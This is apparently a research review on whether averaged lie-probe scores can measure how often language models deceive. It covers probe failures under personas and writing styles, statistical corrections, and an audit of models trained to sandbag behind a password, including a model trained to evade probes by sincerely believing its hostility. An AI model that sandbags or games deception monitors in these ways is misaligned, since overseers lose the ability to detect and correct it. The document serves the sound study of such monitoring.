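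In this comparison, the larger probe's input also included the model's written reasoning, which revealed the hidden goal in every lie. With the reasoning removed and the truthfulness question added, the median over the same seven behaviours is 0.90. For the two gender models, the mean falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the reasoning revealing the goal, but the two changes were made together, so their effects are hard to separate.

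The size of the probe matters much less when the researchers take the difference between the scores for the prewritten answers. With this method, a set of linear probes averaged over several layers had a median AUROC of 0.90 across all eight models, against 0.91 for the largest probe. This suggests that varied training data and a scoring method that cancels the effects of context contributed more to performance than the extra complexity did. That is plausible, but no experiment has tested the two factors separately.

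Asking the model whether it was being untruthful did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability that the model would admit it with the probability that it would deny it, and this also gave a median AUROC of 0.91. This baseline may not work on every model. Cooney and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

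They agree on the evidence against probes trained narrowly on instructions to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results give no reason to trust average scores from the original Apollo probe, and many researchers still use similar probes.

### Roles, instructions and writing style

Ordinary features change a narrowly trained probe's scores. Natarajan and colleagues tested the default Apollo instructions on ten datasets of lies by Gemma 2 9B and found AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest was on a set of MASK examples about known facts, where the probe tended to score honest answers above lies. On prompts like those, a model that lied more would probably get a lower average score.

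In one example, the system prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may be reacting to a model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. The default probe also flagged many innocent pieces of fiction.

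The probe detects lies better when its training instructions suit the type of lie. Training on instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK examples from 0.374 to 0.697. Across all ten datasets, the mean was 0.689 with the default instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative and 0.797 with the best choice for each dataset. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions using the test results. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. An average over a broad mix of contexts combines all these kinds of lies, and the probe's sensitivity varies between them.

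Writing style can matter as much as the role. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models by telling the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was close to 1. When Kumar also told the model to write in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang or formal academic prose, the average AUROC dropped to 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

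Training on four of the styles as well as plain text raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.983. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data. However, the probe in this second experiment read layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained on plain text alone already averaged 0.921 on the other four styles. Most of the recovery therefore came from changing the layer, and the extra styles added 0.062. Both layers had scored nearly perfectly on plain text, so a researcher could not have detected the problem with layer 27 from the ordinary test results.

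Another of Kumar's results is a bigger problem for averages. Between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive were correct answers, because the model had been instructed to lie but told the truth. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probe separated these true answers from honest responses as well as it separated the successful lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every case. The probe was detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention that the model failed to carry out, rather than whether the model lied.

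Suppose researchers give two models the same prompts, some of which ask for lies. One model always obeys, and the other always tells the truth. A probe like Kumar's could still give both similar average scores, since both received the same instructions. The averages would then reflect the prompts far more than the models. Researchers can easily check for this by scoring truthful answers given under instructions to lie. If those answers score as high as the lies, an average over such prompts reveals very little about propensity to deceive.

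### Personas and sincere false beliefs

Instructions to adopt a persona raise a different problem, because they may change what the model believes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, consider a model that says the Earth orbits the Sun but asserts the opposite when playing Aristotle. The model could be saying something it represents as false, or the role could have changed what it represents as true. A post about the study, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, explains that the researchers separate these possibilities by comparing claims that people in the persona's era believed with claims on the same topics that were false in any era. Both kinds are false today, so a difference in how the model represents them must come from the persona.

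Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models accepted between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, up from 3–6% without it. The readings of truth probes, which are trained to separate statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false, shifted along with the answers, as if the models' beliefs had changed. But when Ghosh removed the directions in the activations that the probes relied on, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0–13%, so most of the effect came from elsewhere in the models. Ghosh tested truth probes rather than lie probes, but the finding is a warning that the readings of either kind can follow a model's answers closely without capturing what produces them.

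A probe may also work less well outside the default persona. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, so probes work better under some personas than others.

If a persona or a round of training makes a model sincerely believe a falsehood, the model isn't lying when it states it, and a lie probe should give the statement a low score. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to be equally hostile on one topic. Probes flagged the model trained without justifications over 95% of the time but mostly missed the one trained to see its hostility as protective. Missing the second model is a serious gap in a tool meant to find harmful behaviour, but it may be the right result when estimating how often a model lies. A model can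 therefore have a low average score and still say many false and harmful things.

Cooney and colleagues treat their prompted lies mainly as a way to compare detectors, because some of the role-play prompts may make the model sincerely believe what it says. Averaged scores are subject to the same uncertainty, so for now the safest option is to report scores from persona prompts separately.

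## What the mean of many scores estimates

The third premise was that the mean score recovers the rate of lying, or at least rises and falls with it. Whether this holds depends as much on a model's honest responses as on its lies, so a probe can respond to lying and still give a higher mean score to the model that lies less.

### The mean as a mixture

Let π be the share of a model's responses that are lies, μ_L the mean score of those lies, and μ_H the mean score of all its other responses, which for simplicity count as honest here. Over enough prompts, the averaged score settles at

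π·μ_L + (1 − π)·μ_H = μ_H + π·(μ_L − μ_H)

The average would rise in a straight line with the lying rate if μ_L and μ_H stayed fixed, but two models will usually differ in both. Suppose model A never lies and its honest responses average −0.8. Model B lies in 5% of its responses, its lies average 2, and its honest responses average −1. A's average score is −0.80 and B's is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.85, so the model that never lies gets the higher score.

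B's lies raise its average score by 0.15, but its honest responses score 0.2 lower than A's on average, so B's overall average is 0.05 below A's. B would have to lie in about 6.7% of its responses to match A's average. Testing more prompts makes the wrong answer look more certain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each model answers 10,000 prompts, the gap of 0.05 is about 3.5 times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), which most researchers would take as firm evidence that A lies more.

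Anyone who knew both means for a model could solve the formula for the lying rate:

π = (averaged score − μ_H) / (μ_L − μ_H)

For B this gives (−0.85 + 1) / 3 = 5%, the correct rate. But to find μ_L and μ_H, researchers need a sample of the model's responses already sorted into lies and honest statements. If they instead subtract a baseline score measured on ordinary conversations, that baseline is at best an estimate of μ_H, and they still lack μ_L.

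### Counting flagged responses

The same formula works for a probe with a threshold. Give each response a 1 if the probe flags it and a 0 if not. The mean is then the share of responses flagged, or the apparent rate, q. Among lies the mean is the true-positive rate, t, and among honest responses it is the false-positive rate, f, so

q = π·t + (1 − π)·f = f + π·(t − f)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

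This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive it the same way in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026).

With the corrected Apollo error rates, rounded to 0.73 for t and 0.01 for f, the apparent rate is 1.72% for a model that lies in 1% of its responses and 1.07% for one that lies in 0.1%. The first model lies ten times as often, but the probe flags only 1.6 times as many of its responses. The correction recovers both rates exactly, since 0.0072 / 0.72 is 1% and 0.00072 / 0.72 is 0.1%.

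If the false-positive rate on the second model is actually 0.02, the probe flags 2.07% of its responses. A researcher who still assumes a rate of 0.01 gets a corrected estimate of about 1.5%, which is roughly fifteen times too high and makes the more honest model appear more deceptive than the other one.

If the false-positive rate were really 0.5% instead of the assumed 1%, the estimate would come out at −0.6%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an estimate below 0 or above 1 shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. A researcher who assumes too many false alarms may therefore notice the mistake, but assuming too few gives a plausible number. Assuming too few is probably the more likely mistake, since the 1% comes from ordinary chat, not from prompts that put the model under pressure.

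### What carries over from language-model judges

Most recent work on these corrections concerns language-model judges, which read a response and label it, rather than probes. The same algebra applies to probes because it needs only a yes-or-no label and that label's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of methods that treats the judge's label as a generic stand-in for the truth, so a probe's flag can be used instead. Results for judges show how a correction can fail, but they can't be used to predict the size of the error for a particular probe.

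Error rates can change a lot with the prompt. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, using six kinds of prompt. Some prompts only asked the model to reconsider its answer, while others insisted that the thing existed. An automatic scorer marked which responses made unsupported claims. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another, even though its overall F1 score (a summary of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was high, at 0.916. Each kind of prompt had only 48 responses, so chance could explain part of these differences.

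On 300 matched cases, the scorer measured a rise of 9.3 percentage points in unsupported claims when the user expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The rise was 2.3 points with reference labels from a second language model, and the interval included zero. So three quarters of the apparent effect may have been scoring error.

Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt, on a comparison where the scorer showed a rise of 11.3 points and the reference labels showed 7.0. The corrected rise was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The 48 labelled responses per condition were far too few to estimate the error rates, although using the right rates for each condition is sound in principle.

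### When lies are rare

False positives distort an estimated rate most when the true rate is low. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If that share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Missed violations distort the estimate less, since missing a tenth of them lowers it by only a tenth. The team's rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the probe example above, the false-positive rate was more than nine tenths of the measured rate for the model that lies in 0.1% of its responses.

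Real rates of misbehaviour can be lower still. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use. The grader flagged misbehaviour at rates from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns, though the researchers say its flags may be imperfect.

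Suppose a model lies in 10 of every 100,000 turns. The example probe would flag about 7 of the lies and 1,000 honest turns. Chance alone would typically shift the count of honest turns flagged by about 32 (one standard error), so the 7 lies would be undetectable in the total even if the false-positive rate were known exactly. It would take about 8 million turns for the lies to add two standard errors to the count. Even then, an error of 0.007 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate would be as large as the lies' contribution.

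A developer who only wants to check that the lying rate is below some limit has the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit of α on the true failure rate into a limit of f + (t − f)·α on the flag rate. For the example probe, a 0.1% limit on the lying rate becomes a 1.07% limit on the flag rate, which is only 0.07 percentage points above the 1% flag rate of a model that never lied.

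The false-positive rate is itself an estimate, and a small labelled sample can make it the main source of uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 uninfected people. The corrected figure is compatible with zero even though rapid HIV tests are far more accurate than any current lie probe.

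### Youden's J and weak probes

The denominator of the correction, t − f, is Youden's J. When J is 0, the apparent rate is the same regardless of how often the model lies, so no correction can recover the true rate.

Detectors this uninformative occur in practice. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated quality check on an agent that takes food orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and ignored the quality scores that a language-model judge was producing. The correction cannot recover the defect rate from a flag rate of zero. The probe that caught none of Llama's 139 false denials at a 1% false-positive rate would be equally useless for counting such lies at that threshold.

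Between these extremes, a low J magnifies chance error. If the error rates are known, the variance of the corrected estimate from n responses is

q(1 − q) / (n·J²)

The correction divides the flag rate by J, so it also divides the flag rate's standard error by J. Halving J at the same flag rate therefore doubles the standard error and quadruples the variance, so four times as many responses are needed for the same precision.

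On trained lies, the median balanced accuracy is 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe (J = 0.30) and 0.52 for the Apollo probe (J = 0.04). The table shows how these J values affect an estimate from 1,000 responses if the model lies in 5% of them and the false-positive rate is 1%. The last column gives the error if the false-positive rate is actually 2% but the researcher assumes it is 1%.

| Balanced accuracy | J | Standard error | Error from a wrong false-positive rate |
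|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.9 points | +1.3 points |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.6 points | +3.2 points |
| 0.52 | 0.04 | 8.6 points | +23.8 points |

With a J of 0.04, the standard error is larger than the rate itself. Scoring nearly 90,000 responses would reduce it to the 0.9 points in the top row, which isn't hard with a probe that takes little compute to run. But the extra responses wouldn't change the last column, and a model that lies 5% of the time would still appear to lie in almost 29% of its responses.

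Each of these values of J applies to a single threshold. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. With that AUROC, the best threshold would give a J of about 0.37 if the scores of lies and honest responses followed bell curves of equal width. Finding that threshold would also require labelled responses.

Intervals get very wide when researchers include the uncertainty in the error rates. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the same correction to estimate how often 17 models endorse authoritarian statements. When the models answered survey items in their own words, the estimate for EuroLLM 9B was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. An interval that wide is a weak basis for ranking models, but a narrower one that ignored the judge's errors would have been misleading.

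### Using labelled responses from the model under test

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division by J. The version called PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced, starts from a small sample of responses whose true labels the researchers know and uses the probe to refine it:

estimate = share of lies in the labelled sample + λ × (mean score of the unlabelled responses − mean score of the labelled ones)

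Suppose researchers label 400 of a model's responses and find that 5% are lies. The probe flags 4% of these 400 responses, but 6% of another 10,000 from the same model on the same kinds of prompt. The labelled sample probably contained fewer lies than usual, so the estimate should go up. With λ at 0.8, it becomes 5% + 0.8 × (6% − 4%) = 6.6%.

Honest responses that wrongly set off the probe raise both flag rates equally, on average, so their effect cancels out and the method needs no separate estimate of the false-positive rate. The method accepts predictions from any black box, so researchers can use the raw averaged scores instead of flags, with λ adjusting for their arbitrary scale.

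λ controls how much the probe counts. At 0 the estimate is simply the share of lies in the labelled sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose λ from the data to make the variance as small as possible, so a useless probe gets a λ near 0 and does little harm. A weak probe doesn't do much good either. In the setting of the table above, with plenty of unlabelled responses, a probe with a J of 0.72 removes 56% of the variance, which makes each label worth about 2.3. With a J of 0.30 it removes 18%, and with a J of 0.04 less than 1%.

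Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. This method still needs a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one.

Labels are the main difficulty in using PPI++ with lie probes. They have to be correct and come from the same model and the same mix of contexts as the unlabelled responses. Labelling a lie requires establishing what the model believed, so PPI++ can't be used where nobody can do that.

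A random sample can also miss rare lies. If a model lies in 0.1% of its responses, 400 random responses will probably contain no lies. Dobi and colleagues' method for forbidden content could help here. It uses risk scores only to choose which items to label, with riskier items more likely to be chosen, and then weights the labeled items to correct for their unequal chances of selection.

Researchers could label the 200 responses that the probe scores highest out of 10,000, plus a random 200 of the other 9,800. Each response in the random sample stands for 49 responses. If they find eight lies in the first group and one in the second, the estimated lie rate is (8 + 49) / 10,000, or 0.57%. The one lie in the random sample accounts for most of that figure, so the uncertainty is large. A bad probe makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This seems to be the safest way to measure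 a rate with a lie probe, provided that researchers can label the responses.

### Reusing one model's error rates for another

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a detector's error rates on one model and reuse them for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when the two models have different error rates. In the notation used here, the resulting error in the second model's estimate is

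(π·Δt + (1 − π)·Δf) / J

where Δt and Δf are the differences between the second model's true-positive and false-positive rates and the borrowed ones, and J is the borrowed J. When lies are rare, π is small and nearly all of the error comes from Δf, as in the example where 0.1% became 1.5%.

Fiedler first ran simulations in which one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. In one set, the judge's J was 0.3 for the first model and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. At 0.6, the correction with shared error rates was further from the truth than the uncorrected counts, and its 95% intervals contained the truth less often. Giving each model its own error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula removed much of the bias but left a large variance. PPI++ stayed comparatively stable throughout.

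The real test used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key gave the true accuracy. The shared correction used the judges' error rates on Qwen alone, as if Qwen were the established model and Gemma a new one with no labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

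| Subject | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but with Mistral as the judge, the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it put Gemma 21.8 points behind. Mistral accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and with Mistral as the judge, its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly excluded the true difference.

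The difference between the uncorrected counts already had the wrong sign, and correcting both models with the same error rates couldn't have fixed it. With shared error rates, the f terms cancel, and the estimated difference is the difference in flag rates divided by J. Because J is positive, dividing by it makes the gap look bigger but can't change which model ranks higher.

In maths, a researcher who checked in advance might have concluded that sharing a correction was safe, because Mistral's J differed by 0.12 between the models, with an interval that included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind when the models were practically tied. In law, the uncorrected difference was almost exactly right, but only because two large errors happened to nearly cancel. Mistral's labels put Gemma's accuracy at 72% when it was really 33%, and overstated Qwen's by nearly as much.

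Switching to PPI++ doesn't fix the problem with sharing a calibration between models. Fiedler shows that if the labelled responses come from a different model, the only λ that gives an unbiased estimate is 1/J, which reduces the formula to the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ has an advantage only when there are labels on the model under test. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the values, with its interval, and treating these as warning signs rather than a pass mark.

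Sharing error rates across models is probably even harder to justify for lie probes than for judges, because a judge is the same for every model, whereas Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for each one. On prompted lies, the balanced accuracy of their Apollo probes ranged from 0.64 for Qwen3-4B to 0.95 for several larger models, so J ranged from 0.28 to 0.90. Even if the false-positive rates were identical, using the higher J for Qwen3-4B would cut its estimated lying rate to less than a third of the true one.

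## Comparing the averages of different models

The fourth premise was that the means are comparable between models, so that a higher average indicates more lying. Raw averages don't meet this premise because they have no common unit. Each model has its own activations and usually its own probe, so a score of 0.4 on one model may not mean the same thing as a score of 0.4 on another.

A probe trained on one model often can't run on another. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token and that of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, so a list of weights made for one doesn't fit the other. Even if the lengths match, nothing makes two separately trained models use the same position in the list for the same purpose. Researchers therefore usually train a new probe for each model.

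Probes trained on the same examples can still have different scales in different models. Multiplying a probe's w and b by ten makes its average score ten times as large but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the responses stay in the same order. Logistic regression fixes the scale by treating the score as the log-odds that an example came from the deceptive half of the training set, so a score of 3 means a probability of about 95%. But that probability holds only for text like the training examples, and the size of the weights depends on how easily the two halves separate in each model. If they separate easily, the scores tend to be more extreme on other text too.

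Activations also differ in size. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that the typical size of activations varied substantially between checkpoints of a single training run. Projections onto persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, vary too. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a projection onto the assistant character's vector of 47.0 for high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and 20.3 for low-resource ones. Dividing by the vector's length may not solve this, since *Neural Transparency* (2025) did so and still got scores on very different scales for different traits.

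### Subtracting a control score

The simplest remedy is to subtract each model's average score on a control distribution, a set of ordinary and presumably honest conversations. If c is that average, then in the notation of the previous section the adjusted average is

π·(μ_L − μ_H) + (μ_H − c)

The subtraction removes any constant that the probe adds to all of a model's scores. It doesn't correct for scale, so the gap between the scores of lies and honest answers, μ_L − μ_H, can still differ between models. It also doesn't remove μ_H − c, which is how much higher honest answers to the test prompts score than ordinary chat.

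Suppose model X never lies, but its honest answers on the test score 0.6 points higher than its chat responses. Model Y lies in 20% of its test responses. Its honest answers score only 0.1 points higher than its chat responses, and its lies score 2 points higher than its honest answers. The adjusted average is 0.6 for X and 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 for Y, so X appears more prone to deceive than Y.

A control distribution that resembles the test would keep μ_H − c small. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the closer the control conversations are to the test, the harder it is to be sure the model is honest in them. If it deceives in them too, c goes up and the adjusted average goes down. A model that deceives everywhere could then have an adjusted average no higher than that of a model that never deceives.

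### Fixing the false-positive rate

Researchers can also set each model's threshold so that the probe flags 1% of its control responses, then compare the shares of test responses flagged. Cooney and colleagues set every model's threshold this way, using its responses to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. These shares have a common unit. Multiplying a probe's weights by ten also multiplies its threshold by ten, so the probe flags the same responses.

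Comparing two models' averages assumes that their probes have the same false-positive rate on the test and catch the same share of lies. Suppose two models each lie in 10% of their responses, and both probes flag 1% of honest responses. If one probe catches 91% of lies and the other catches 29%, the probes flag 10.0% and 3.8% of all responses. The second model looks much more honest only because its probe is worse. Correcting both results with the same error rates wouldn't help. Detection rates this far apart are realistic, given how much the Apollo probe's performance varied across models.

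The false-positive rate is more believable when the control responses resemble the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of their eight model organisms so that the probe flagged 2% of that model's honest denials of hidden goals. Those denials resemble the lies much more closely than ordinary chat does. But this method requires knowing which denials are honest, and an auditor usually doesn't know that about an unfamiliar model.

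### Scoring paired answers

A third approach is to compare models by the score difference used by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who subtract the score for the prewritten answer "No" from the score for "Yes" when the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. The subtraction removes the constant b as well as the effects of context. Zero is also a meaningful dividing point, because the difference should be positive after a lie, when "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, and negative after an honest response.

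The size of the difference still depends on the probe's scale. Counting how often the difference is positive would avoid this, but a probe might still score the word "Yes" higher than "No", by different amounts in different models. Asking a second question to which the lying answer is "No" and averaging the two differences should cancel most of that effect.

This method also assumes that the question works equally well on every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three follow-up questions on agents that had been pursuing hidden side tasks. A probe's AUROC varied between questions by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. A comparison between a small model and a large one could therefore depend heavily on the question's wording.

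### One probe for models with the same base

If two models come from the same base model, one probe can score both. The researchers train it once, freeze its weights and apply it to each model, so the difference in averages is

w · (mean activations of A − mean activations of B)

Both averages are now on the same scale, and b cancels. The comparison still assumes that fine-tuning hasn't changed how the model represents lying or moved its activations along w for some reason unrelated to lying.

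The best evidence on this comes from probes for harmful requests rather than lies. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base on text written by a stronger model (distillation). The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

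Tsatsos also measured how much of the separation between the two classes the probe kept in the distilled models, which is more informative for averages. It kept 88% to 98%, while the rotation alone would have left 82% to 86%. If lie probes behaved the same way, fine-tuning would shrink the gap between lies and honest responses only slightly. But neither the AUROC nor the separation can rule out a shift of all the scores together. Adding 1 to every score on a fine-tuned model leaves both unchanged but raises the average by 1, which could look like a large increase in lying.

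A shared base seems to matter. Tsatsos notes that in earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, directions for detecting "sleeper agents" (models that misbehave only after a trigger) generalised between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. Even with the same base, a frozen probe can fail for trivial reasons. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the original prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly, so a comparison between models should at least use prompts of equal length.

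*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) includes a check that would suit lie probes. The researchers trained probes for true and false statements on an unmodified model, froze them, and measured how much their readings drifted on each fine-tuned version. A lie probe could be checked by scoring the same set of known honest responses on the original and fine-tuned models and comparing the averages. Cooney and colleagues instead trained new detectors for every model organism, so their raw scores are not on a common scale, even between models with the same base.

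### The sandbagging audit

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published a study that directly tested judging whole models partly from probe scores. A red team prepared five models, and a team of auditors tried to identify which were sandbagging (hiding their abilities on tests). The two sandbagging models did better when the prompt contained a password, which showed that they had the ability.

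The auditors estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. In the first phase they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, and in the second they could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | Built from | Sandbagging? | Credence, phase one | Credence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes, on one hacking task | 93% | 49% |
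| Baobab | Devstral Small | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Mistral Large | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They were suspicious of all three benign models at first, and recommended only Cedar for deployment. Their credences may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded credences of at least 90% for sandbaggers and at most 50% for benign models.

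This isn't a clean test of averaged probe scores, because most of the first-phase judgements came from looking for prompts that improved a model's performance. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have produced somewhat better predictions. The rules also barred the auditors from comparing the five models with one another. They could compare each only with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reference model they knew to be benign.

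For each model, the auditors trained Apollo-style probes at a middle layer and at the final layer. They relied mostly on the final layer, fearing that the red team had fine-tuned only the last few. Before training, they rescaled each activation number by its mean and spread on the training data, which removes some of the difference in scale between models. To get a score for each response, they took the mean over its tokens. To compare a model with the reference, they used

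adjusted score = score − model's control median + reference model's control median

This makes the two control medians equal, but it doesn't equalise the spread of the scores or the gap between honest and deceptive responses. The control set was also small and very simple. It consisted of prewritten replies to prompts such as a greeting, a question about the capital of France and a request for a factorial function. The test tasks included hacking challenges and graduate-level science questions.

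Cedar was the successful case. Its scores were clearly higher than the reference model's on many tasks, at both layers, with and without the control adjustment. The scores fell when the researchers later supplied the password. This is the study's strongest comparison, because both sets of scores come from the same weights and probe. Cedar also scored higher than the original Llama model, and the difference remained when the researchers compared only correct answers or only incorrect ones. The exception was noughts and crosses, where the probes tended to score games that Cedar played correctly higher than games it blundered by sandbagging. An average can therefore identify the model more prone to deceive even when the probe ranks individual responses in the wrong order.

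The probes were useless on Oak, since their scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. Oak mostly underperforms by making faulty tool calls, which needn't involve any false statement, so a perfect lie probe might have missed it too. But the final-layer probe also failed a more basic check. Its scores didn't rise when the auditors told Oak to underperform, so they rightly disregarded it. Oak and Cedar share a base model, so a common base doesn't ensure that separately trained probes will work equally well.

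The red team had trained some of the models to have harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that it expected to set off the probes. These habits did so in Baobab. The auditors could see which phrases were responsible but had no clean way to correct the scores.

Maple's scores were high relative to its control score, which made the auditors suspicious. After the game, the researchers replaced the small control set with Alpaca, which is broader, and Maple's scores were no longer elevated. The model and its test answers had not changed, so the false suspicion came entirely from the choice of control conversations. With Alpaca as the control set, the benign models' scores were generally not elevated.

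The auditors distrusted the probes because they couldn't tell whether the probes had learned to detect deception or something else. They had tested the probes on held-out training examples, on models told to underperform and on 53 synthetic chats, only seven of which they had classed as plainly benign. These tests were enough to reveal the failure on Oak but not to make the result on Cedar convincing. Taylor and colleagues think that looking more closely at which tokens set off the probes would have raised confidence in some of them, though probably not to a high level. The study had one team of auditors and five models in its main game, which is too few to show how often such judgements would be right.

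### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in July 2025, gives more favourable evidence about averages. To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, the researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it. They average the activations in each condition and subtract:

v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

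Researchers can measure how far fine-tuning moves a model's average activations along the vector for a personality trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), when models were fine-tuned on narrow data, those that moved further along a trait's vector also showed more of that trait.

That supports the idea that an average over activations can measure a property of a whole model. But this problem is easier than the one the auditors faced, because each fine-tuned model has a known base model and the researchers can use one direction for all models that share it. A prediction that works for models that fine-tuning has made very different also may not work for models that differ only slightly.

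The main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, none of which is the same as deception. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the evil persona as one that uses deception as a means, but a model can be cruel without lying. Hallucination isn't lying under the definition used here. These traits are also easier to check than lying, because another language model can usually judge from the text alone whether a response is sycophantic.

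Later work shows that persona directions can survive a lot of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and added them to the activations of the finished chat model. The vectors still strengthened the intended traits, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. But their scale did not carry over between checkpoints, so the researchers had to rescale the intervention by the typical size of the activations to make its strength comparable.

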